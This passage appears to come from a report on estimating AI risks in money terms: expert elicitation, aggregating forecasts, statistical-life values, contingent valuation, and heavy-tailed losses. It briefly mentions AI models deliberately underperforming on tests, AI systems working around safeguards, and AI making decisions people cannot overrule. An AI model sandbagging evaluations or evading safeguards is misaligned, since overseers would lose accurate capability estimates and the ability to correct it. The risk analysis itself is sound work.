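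### How the experts gave their estimates

No data connect benchmark scores with the success of real attacks, so step five depends on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting numerical judgments from specialists. In the cyber study, experts estimated one factor on the assumption that a particular task was the hardest an AI model could solve, meaning that the model succeeded more than nine times in ten. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives five points on a curve. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark results to place it on the curve without consulting the experts again.

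Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This format comes from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who name both limits first tend to give wider ranges than people who start from a single number.

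The protocol is a form of *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates in rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made estimates alone, discussed disagreements with the others in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), and then made final estimates.

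The nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. That scenario alone has ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, with limits and reasons, in each round. The work took weeks or months. To shorten it, the researchers skipped any probability that was already at least 85%, because AI could raise it by no more than 18%.

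### From best guesses to one number

An expert's best guess is usually the value that seems most likely, and this can be well below the average that an expected cost requires. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks the invented outage has a frequency between 1% and 9%, and most likely 2%. The average is (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) ÷ 6 = 3%, which gives an expected cost of $300 million. The $200 million figure is therefore correct only if the 2% is already an average.

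Dark speculation also leaves open how to combine estimates from several experts. Suppose two experts' estimates differ by a factor of four at every step of the outage.

| | Faults per year | Pass testing | Spread | Frequency per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A (invented) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | $1.6 billion |
| Expert B (invented) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | $25 million |

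The average of the two frequencies is about 8% a year, or $810 million. Averaging each step before multiplying gives about 4%, or $390 million. The *geometric mean*, the square root of the two frequencies' product, is exactly 2%, or $200 million.

The plain average of the frequencies is right if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because the higher cost then has an even chance. Averaging each step separately loses the fact that the same person gave all the high figures. The geometric mean suits experts whose errors are random around a single true value, but it gives little weight to the possibility that the pessimist is right. Murray and colleagues use the first approach. Each run of their simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that person, which weights the experts equally and keeps each expert's high or low figures together.

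Some elicitation methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Experts are *well calibrated* if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, or their 80% ranges contain the truth in eight cases out of ten. A common measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

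Such scores hardly help in comparing forecasts of rare events. In a year without the invented outage, a forecaster who said 2% scores 0.0004 and one who said 0.2% scores 0.000004, so the second gets the better score even if the first is right. Only years with an outage correct this, and it would take roughly a thousand years of scores to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Scoring experts on how often faults pass testing would be far quicker, which is another reason to split a scenario into steps. However, good scores on that step would not prove that the same experts judge the rarer steps well.

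The cyber study had no outcomes to score estimates against, so its researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the experts' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently did not adjust their confidence at all. Even an expert with a high score could be inaccurate, since the whole group could be wrong.

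### Human experts compared with simulated ones

Because the human study was slow, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates for all nine scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

For the ransom scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Both groups started from the same baseline figures, which may explain part of the agreement. They differed much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

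These differences multiply. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3% of the human experts' figure. The largest actual gap between estimates of the risk added by AI was more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

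Both groups made mistakes. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders attackers, and may have overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model than from a less capable one, even though they were told that the more capable model could do everything the other could. They also gave narrower ranges than the humans. One language model played all five simulated experts, so they may share its opinions, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

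### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than with no AI. The largest increase was in fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought that AI could already help write convincing personal messages. The estimates rose further for an AI model able to solve every benchmark task. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

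The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder highly skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method. The baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, which raises an average, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This could lower the average even where the simulated experts thought AI made little difference.

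Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the reliance on simulated experts for eight of the nine scenarios is a strong reason to follow that advice. The models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities despite the developer's safeguards, and they leave out any new defenses. Both omissions tend to make the estimates too high. The estimates may also be too low, because the experts estimated the average damage from an attack, which is hard to judge when rare disasters make up much of it. The researchers recommend estimating such disasters separately.

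The individual steps of the estimate are more useful than the totals at this stage. A security company that rejects a result can find the step it disputes and propose another number. It can also see which steps affect the result most, and therefore where a better benchmark or a new experiment would narrow the range.

### Disagreement between specialists and forecasters

Experts differ even more about AI catastrophes than about cyberattacks. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute held for specialists and superforecasters. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.4%. The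 two groups' estimates remained far apart even though participants spent months exchanging arguments and had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

A smaller project by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together a group that was worried about AI and a group, mostly superforecasters, that was not. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the other. The groups were chosen because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. But the gap remained wide after the discussions, which shows that discussion alone may not bring opinions together.

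Publishing an expected cost for each group is more informative than averaging the two groups' estimates, because the average would be close to half the higher figure and would hide the disagreement. It is unclear which group to trust about 2100. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried.

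### How errors multiply

An estimate made by splitting a scenario into steps is still uncertain, because each step has its own error and the errors multiply. If each of the three figures behind the 2% could be three times too high or too low, the 2% could be 27 times too high or too low if all three err in the same direction.

If three errors, each a factor of 3, are independent, some will probably cancel out. The usual way to combine them is to take their logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which for three errors of 1.1 is about 1.9. Converting back gives a factor of about 7. If all three errors go in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

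| Errors in the three steps | Frequency per year | Expected cost per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $200 million |
| Independent, combined factor of about 7 | 0.3% to 13% | $30 million to $1.3 billion |
| Same direction, factor of 27 | 0.07% to 54% | $7 million to $5.4 billion |

The range of 1% to 4% that seemed reasonable in Section 1 now looks much too narrow. To justify it, the analyst would have to know each step to within a factor of about 1.5 if the errors were independent, or 1.26 if they were not. The $10 billion loss is also uncertain. If it too could be off by a factor of three, the combined factor becomes 9 if the errors are independent and 81 if they are not.

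Measuring one step exactly would reduce the factor of 7 only to about 5, because the other two steps would still be uncertain. It would reduce the factor of 27 to 9. Learning why the errors are correlated can therefore be more useful than measuring any one step.

Errors in these figures are often correlated. If the developer's own staff supply all three, they may be too optimistic about each. Murray and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which tests understate what an AI model can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly. Every estimate that uses the test results would then be too low, in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such an understatement to matter more than any other number in their risk models, but they have not yet included it.

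### When bands are enough

Given errors this large, an analyst might prefer not to give exact figures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each harm in a broad band of likelihood and another of severity, each typically covering a factor of ten. Assessors trace how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access could lead to harm, and also work backward from possible harms to their causes. As Murray and colleagues describe the framework, assessors estimate likelihood from three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

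Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities make sense for a power grid, where engineers know how often each part fails, but not for an AI system, which has no comparable parts and may fail in ways nobody expected. The argument is strongest for loss of control, because an AI system that works around a safeguard changes the probability of the next step. It is weaker for the invented outage, which depends mostly on how well people test and release software.

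In this system, the outage might fall in a likelihood band of 1% to 10% a year and a severity band of $3 billion to $30 billion. Its expected cost would be between $30 million and $3 billion a year. The likelihood band is narrower than the 0.3% to 13% range that results from three independent threefold errors, although the cost range looks crude.

Bands are enough to decide which harms to study first, or to separate a harm that costs millions a year from one that costs billions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also accepts bands. Ziosi and colleagues say developers may describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities with a range of damages in euros. They warn that a single number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when used to compare very different risks.

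Adding up harms requires numbers. Fifty different harms that each have a frequency of 0.1% a year would together cause an event about every twenty years. At 1% each, they would cause one about every two years, yet each harm could be labeled "unlikely" in both cases.

An analyst also needs numbers to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. Suppose that releasing updates to a hundred firms first would cost the developer $50 million a year and halve the frequency of the outage. If that frequency is 2% a year, the precaution would save $100 million a year on average. It pays for itself as long as the frequency is above 1%, so the analyst only needs to know which side of 1% the frequency is on. The range of 0.3% to 13% includes values on both sides, so the developer's best next step would be to collect more evidence on how its faults get through.

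## Putting a money value on harms that nobody trades

Suppose that some of the 4,000 client firms in the invented outage run hospitals, pharmacies and ambulance services, and that 300 people die because the model no longer schedules staff or takes orders. The average loss of $10 billion then consists of $7 billion in lost business and $3 billion for the deaths, at $10 million each. An accountant can check most of the $7 billion against market prices. Nobody buys or sells lives, so the $10 million has to come from less direct evidence, which doesn't exist for some harms.

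### Repair costs and lost output

When a harm damages something that has a market price, its cost is the price of repair or replacement plus the output lost in the meantime. Lost output is smaller than lost sales. Suppose the client firms miss $12 billion of sales during the three days. Customers make $3 billion of those purchases later or from competitors, and the firms save $3 billion on unused fuel and materials. Overtime and data recovery add $1 billion, which brings the cost to $7 billion. A client that lost a sale to a competitor would still claim the loss in court, but society loses little because the competitor gained the sale.

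The previous section's figure of about $830,000 per firm per day included a money value for the deaths. Lost business alone accounts for about $580,000 of that, which is the figure an accountant should check.

Repair cost doesn't help value a harm that nobody can repair. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, call restoration a "vacuous concept" when an oil spill kills large numbers of animals and disrupts ecosystems for years. Likewise, no one can make medical records secret again after an AI system leaks them, or reverse the 300 deaths.

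### What dangerous jobs reveal about the value of safety

People trade small risks of death for money. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that people consider safety when they choose jobs and buy products. Inferring a value from these choices is called *revealed preference*.

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year for $1,000 more in pay. On average, one of them will die from the added risk, and together they receive $10 million. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*, the money people accept for small increases in their risk of death, or give up for small reductions, scaled up to one expected death. It is not the amount any one worker would accept in exchange for certain death.

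In practice, economists compare wages across jobs with different death rates and try to remove the effects of education, experience and location. The estimate can still be wrong if workers misjudge the danger, or if a dangerous job pays more because it is also dirty or far from home. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than the patients who would die in the outage.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. The $10 million in the invented case is somewhat below the current figure.

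Economists disagree about whether the published evidence is biased. Studies that find no extra pay for dangerous work are less likely to be published, which raises the average published estimate. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, calculate that correcting for this reduces the average wage-based value by 70% to 80%. Viscusi (2014), in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, finds no statistically significant bias in studies that use better counts of deaths at work. His corrected ranges always include the values that government agencies use.

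The dispute matters less for the outage because most of the losses are business losses. The $2.5 million in the table below is the example's figure reduced by 75%.

| Value of a statistical life | Cost of 300 deaths | Total loss | Expected cost per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $0.75 billion | $7.75 billion | $155 million |
| $10 million | $3 billion | $10 billion | $200 million |
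| $14.2 million | $4.26 billion | $11.26 billion | $225 million |

Deaths would make up nearly all of the loss from an engineered pathogen, so the same range would change the estimate almost sixfold. Regulators also have their own reasons to prefer one figure to another. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value, it cited flaws in the evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules.

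### Asking people what they would pay

Some losses don't change anyone's behavior. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden later estimated the direct loss from cancelled recreation there at $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound cared about what had happened to it. Economists call the value people place on things they don't use *passive-use value*. They can measure it only by *stated preference*, which means asking people what they would pay, usually through a *contingent valuation* survey in which respondents decide whether to pay for a described benefit.

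The State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, paid for such a survey. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months designing it, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people in person. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another one with escort ships. Then they asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a stated one-time tax. They repeated the question with a higher amount if the answer was yes and a lower amount if it was no. When two designs seemed equally sound, the researchers chose the one likely to give a lower total. For example, they showed no pictures of oiled birds, and they counted "don't know" as a no.

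The median household would pay about $30. Multiplying that by roughly 90 million English-speaking households gives $2.8 billion, the total in the original report. The median is a cautious choice because the total the public would pay depends on the average, which is higher. Counting each household at the lowest amount consistent with its answers gives an average of about $54 and a total of $4.87 billion. A curve fitted to the answers gives $79 and $7.19 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion and separately spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration.

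Even the highest total may be too low for a legal claim. The public owned what Exxon damaged, so the right measure is the compensation people would have accepted for the damage. That is at least as much as they would have paid to prevent it, and can be much more. Surveys rarely ask about compensation because respondents do not believe anyone would offer it. Measuring what people would pay can also understate the external costs of AI, which fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

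Exxon sponsored a conference volume that attacked the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher for a verdict. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that such surveys can provide useful information, even about passive use, if they meet strict conditions. The main ones are to:

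- draw a random sample and obtain a high response rate
- interview people in person
- ask for a vote on a program at a stated cost
- describe the program accurately
- choose the more conservative design when in doubt
- check that respondents understand and accept the description
- ask them afterwards why they voted as they did
- test the questionnaire carefully beforehand

The Alaska survey already met most of them.

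### Whether the answers mean anything

Critics of these surveys mainly complain that respondents don't actually have to pay, and that their answers hardly depend on how much harm the money would prevent. In *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers stayed between $78 and $88. If people will pay about the same to save a hundred times as many birds, they may be paying for the feeling of having helped.

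Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) describes a later survey by Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. The survey directly tested the complaint about size. Interviewers questioned 3,656 people in person in 2013 and 2014, told them all that another spill would happen within 15 years, and described a program that would prevent a specific set of injuries. Some respondents heard a short list of oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others heard a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Each respondent then voted on a one-time tax, set at random to one of five amounts.

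| One-time tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor, short list | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| In favor, long list | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support falls as the tax rises, and at every tax it is higher for the longer list of injuries. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the injuries on the shorter list and at least $153 to prevent those on the longer one. Across 112.6 million households, $153 comes to $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement totalled $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources.

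The result only narrowly disproves the claim that respondents ignore the size of the harm, because the $17 gap between the two averages has a standard error of about $9. It is also hard to say how large the gap should be, since people may value the dolphins, corals and turtles at only an eighth as much as the rest, or may have barely adjusted their answers for them.

Defenders answer the first complaint by arguing that a person who votes yes or no on a tax the government can enforce does best by answering truthfully, provided the person believes that the vote might matter and the tax would be real. The Gulf researchers encouraged that belief by writing to each household on Department of Commerce letterhead, but nobody can be sure that this worked. About $122 of the $153 comes from the 28% who accepted the highest tax, so the total depends mostly on whether those households would really have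 paid $435.

Repeating the Alaska survey nationally two years later produced almost the same values. This stability is some reassurance, but the answers could have been exaggerated both times. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* reports that critics think including such values makes damage assessments arbitrary. Leaving them out sets the value at zero, which is surely wrong for the Sound. A reasonable compromise is to report the survey value on its own line so that skeptics can subtract it.

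Researchers can also use surveys to value risks of death, but selective publication is an even bigger problem in surveys than in wage studies. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of the average published survey value to this selection, so wage evidence is the better source for valuing the 300 deaths.

A survey about a new AI harm would be harder to design than one about an oil spill. The interviewers in both spill surveys described damage that scientists had already measured. In a survey to value a general loss of trust in video evidence, for example, interviewers would have to describe something nobody has seen, and their description would largely determine the answers.

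### Jones's calculation for a risk to everyone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much to spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than annual US output of about $85,000 a person. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 would be roughly 5% of output each year. The 1% is an assumption, though it lies between the 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 that forecasters gave and the 3% that AI specialists gave.

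Jones supports these large numbers with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, by working and shopping less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. Jones concedes that the analogy has many limits, including that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Another difference is that people who stayed home in 2020 were mostly protecting themselves and their families, while someone who pays for AI safety research bears the whole cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much people would pay voluntarily.

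The $100,000 is an expected cost per person. Justified spending is a different quantity, because it also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. A harm with an enormous expected cost justifies no spending on prevention if nothing can prevent it. Jones therefore adds an assumption about effectiveness, which in simplified notation is

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ᵍ

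Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and g is total spending in years of national output. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's output would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5, so spending a year's output would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The model then solves for the level of spending at which the loss from giving up a little more consumption equals the value of the extra chance of survival. In the baseline, that level is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

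| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main assumptions. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the right amount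 at 1% of US output or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

No data support the assumptions about effectiveness. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) pointed to this gap and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's formula excludes that possibility, because in it more spending never raises the risk.

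The results also conflict with the $100,000 he starts from. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's output, and would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, and even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, spending is a share of ten years' output, but the value of life is in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline would bring a benefit of about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Some spending would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.4%, or if money were more effective at reducing it than Jones assumes.

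His $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, and it gives a simple test for any proposed budget. Spending 1% of output a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* comes closer to calculating an expected cost, though it is a forum post whose author says they haven't checked the workings. It starts from the 0.73% chance that superforecasters, in the tournament described in the previous section, gave to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. That implies about 300,000 expected American deaths. At $7 million a life, and with future losses discounted by 3% a year, reducing the risk by 1% of its current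 level would be worth up to $8.4 billion to the US government. The whole risk therefore has an expected cost of about $840 billion, or $30 billion for each of the 28 years from 2022 to 2050. Using the specialists' forecast of 5% would make the cost about seven times larger.

### From small risks to the death of everyone

The $10 million figure comes from evidence on risks of around 1 in 10,000, but Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. A worker who accepts $1,000 for the small risk would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and might also refuse $100,000 to accept one. As the risk grows, wealth limits what people can pay to avoid it, while the compensation they would demand to accept it has no limit. Multiplying by $10 million may therefore overstate what people would pay to avoid a large risk and understate what they would demand to accept it.

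In Jones's earlier work, the acceptable risk from AI depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can test at this scale. His August 2025 slides describe a 2024 thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, society should accept a 33% risk of extinction for that growth. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk would rise back to about 25%, because people would gain years of life as well as goods.

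Wage data also reflect the choices of people who expect others to survive. A miner who accepts a dangerous job expects his children to live on and society to continue without him. A disease that is certain to kill one person in a hundred poses the same risk to each person as a 1% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is also the same, so using the value of a statistical life gives both the same expected cost. Yet most people would probably think the second far worse, since no one would be left to recover and everything they hoped to leave behind would be lost. Someone who cares only about personal survival has no reason to distinguish the two. The value of a statistical life fits that person best, so it probably understates what humanity would lose if everyone died.

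Jones's baseline also gives no weight to people not yet born. When he includes them, he counts a future population the size of the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult today, which triples the value of avoiding extinction. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasize that trillions of people might live in the future. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk to a trillion lives has an expected cost of $100 quadrillion, about 3,000 times the yearly output of the United States.

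Better data can't settle whether to count those future lives, because that is a question of ethics. Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists loses nothing, while others think the lost future would be the worst part of extinction. The discount rate matters almost as much. A life two hundred years from now counts for about 14% of a present one at 1% a year, but only 0.3% at 3%. If an analyst included future people in the main total, they would far outweigh every other item, and readers may reject the choice to count them. It is better to give the figure for people alive today first and show any allowance for future people separately, with the number counted and the discount rate.

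### Harms without a price

Suppose a government uses an AI model to identify and imprison its critics. An analyst can estimate the prisoners' lost wages, and a survey might find what people would pay to avoid a year in jail. Neither amount measures the violation of the prisoners' rights. Putting a price on that violation implies that it would be acceptable if someone gained enough from it, but rights are meant to protect people even then. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the same violation would appear to cost less if the victims were poor.

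Respondents sometimes reject the idea of paying. In the Alaska survey, about 18% objected that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and Carson and colleagues calculate that without such protests the median willingness to pay would have been $37 instead of $30. A survey asking citizens what they would pay to keep the vote would presumably meet much more resistance, with good reason.

Loss of political control is even harder to value in money. It could mean that a small group uses AI to make itself impossible to remove from office, or that AI systems make decisions that people can no longer overrule. No one has ever made a choice between money and such an outcome that would reveal a price. The loss might also be permanent, and the people affected would no longer have the institutions they need to demand compensation or change course.

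Leaving a harm unpriced is risky too, because people reading a total tend to count missing values as zero. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped calculating the dollar value of the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considered the past figures too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency had valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million (Lubin, *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life*). It continued to count industry's costs in dollars, and critics accused it of valuing life at zero. The agency replied that leaving out a dollar figure did not mean ignoring the health effects.

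Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the agency will still report how much each rule reduces emissions. But readers learn much less from tons of emissions than from a number of deaths, and the agency had decades of wage evidence for putting a money value on deaths. The case for leaving out a price is far stronger for political control, where no comparable evidence exists.

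An analyst can describe such a harm in its own units by estimating how often it might happen, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it is reversible. In a variant of the invented case, suppose that one outage in ten disrupts an election and prevents 100,000 people from voting. The expected number is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100,000, or 200 lost votes a year. The analyst would report an expected loss of $200 million and 200 votes a year.

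A regulator can use the second number without agreeing on a price for the harm. The precaution in the previous section, releasing updates to a hundred firms first, costs $50 million a year and halves the frequency of the outage. If that frequency were 0.8% a year without the precaution, the precaution would save $40 million a year, $10 million less than it costs. It would also prevent 40 lost votes a year. The regulator then only has to decide whether preventing a lost vote is worth at least $250,000.

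Lawmakers can also set a limit that doesn't depend on any price. Mondaq points out that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. A legislature could treat some uses of AI the same way, by deciding what risk to elections or basic rights it will tolerate before anyone calculates what a precaution would cost.

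## Adding up the losses when a few extreme cases dominate

The $10 billion loss in the invented case is an average, so most outages could cost less than that if a rare one cost far more. A loss distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare, extreme losses make up much or all of the average. If AI losses have a heavy tail, their average is hard to estimate, even if the analyst studies ordinary cases carefully.

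### An average made of losses nobody has seen

Suppose that the cost of an outage follows a *Pareto distribution* with a minimum, m, of $5 billion. The chance that an outage costs more than some amount x is then

(m ÷ x)^α

where α, the *tail index*, sets how quickly large losses become rare. At α = 2, doubling the loss makes it four times rarer. At α = 1.1, doubling the loss makes it only about twice as rare. The average loss is

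αm ÷ (α − 1)

which is $10 billion at α = 2, as before, and $55 billion at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below the average is infinite, because each further range of larger losses adds as much to it as the last, or more.

No outage can cost an infinite amount, so an analyst might cap the loss at $10 trillion, about a third of a year's US output. Counting every larger loss as $10 trillion cuts the $55 billion average to about $32 billion. The table gives the average for several caps. All figures are invented.

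| Tail index α | Median loss | Average, capped at $1 trillion | Average, capped at $10 trillion | Average, capped at $100 trillion | Average, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1.5 | $7.9 billion | $14 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 1.1 | $9.4 billion | $26 billion | $32 billion | $36 billion | $55 billion |
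| 1 | $10 billion | $31 billion | $43 billion | $55 billion | Infinite |

The cap hardly matters at α = 2, but at α = 1.1 it matters as much as anything the analyst could learn from data. The median loss changes little from row to row, so observing an ordinary outage barely helps the analyst tell which row is right.

At α = 1.1, nearly half of the $55 billion average loss comes from outages that cost more than $10 trillion. Only about one outage in 4,300 is that large, so with a 2% chance of an outage each year, one would occur less than once every 200,000 years on average. In a record of 100 outages, which would take about 5,000 years to collect, the largest loss would typically be about $460 billion and the average about $25 billion, less than half the true average.

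Estimating the tail index, α, directly is no easier. An analyst would need data on nearly 500 outages to distinguish an α of 1.1, which implies a finite average loss, from an α of 1, which implies an infinite one. Only one similar event, the CrowdStrike failure, has happened so far.

The standard deviation is even more sensitive to extreme losses than the average. In Section 1, where every outage costs $10 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly total is $1.4 billion. If outage costs instead follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the expected cost is still $200 million a year, but the standard deviation is infinite. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite and that the moment-generating function yields all the other moments. The second assumption appears to exclude every Pareto distribution, so their results may not hold for the harms that worry them most.

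### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An analyst who is unsure of the tail index α can't make an infinite expected loss finite by averaging over the possible values of α. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 99% chance that α is 2 and a 1% chance that it is 1. Without a cap on losses, the expected loss is infinite when α is 1, so the average over both cases is infinite too.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a related result that he called the "dismal theorem". It deals with consumption, meaning what people have left to use and enjoy after climate damage. The argument has five steps:

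1. People want to know how much consumption to give up today in exchange for one certain extra unit in the distant future.
2. Future consumption is uncertain, and nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes scatter. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
3. The analyst therefore averages over every spread that fits the observations. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve for any given spread, the averaged curve has a heavier tail, in which probabilities shrink much more slowly as the outcomes get worse.
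4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. As outcomes get worse, this value grows exponentially.
5. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the worst outcomes dominate the total and the answer to the question in step 1 is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. Ignorance about the spread is enough to produce a heavy tail, so the theorem doesn't depend on assuming one at the start.

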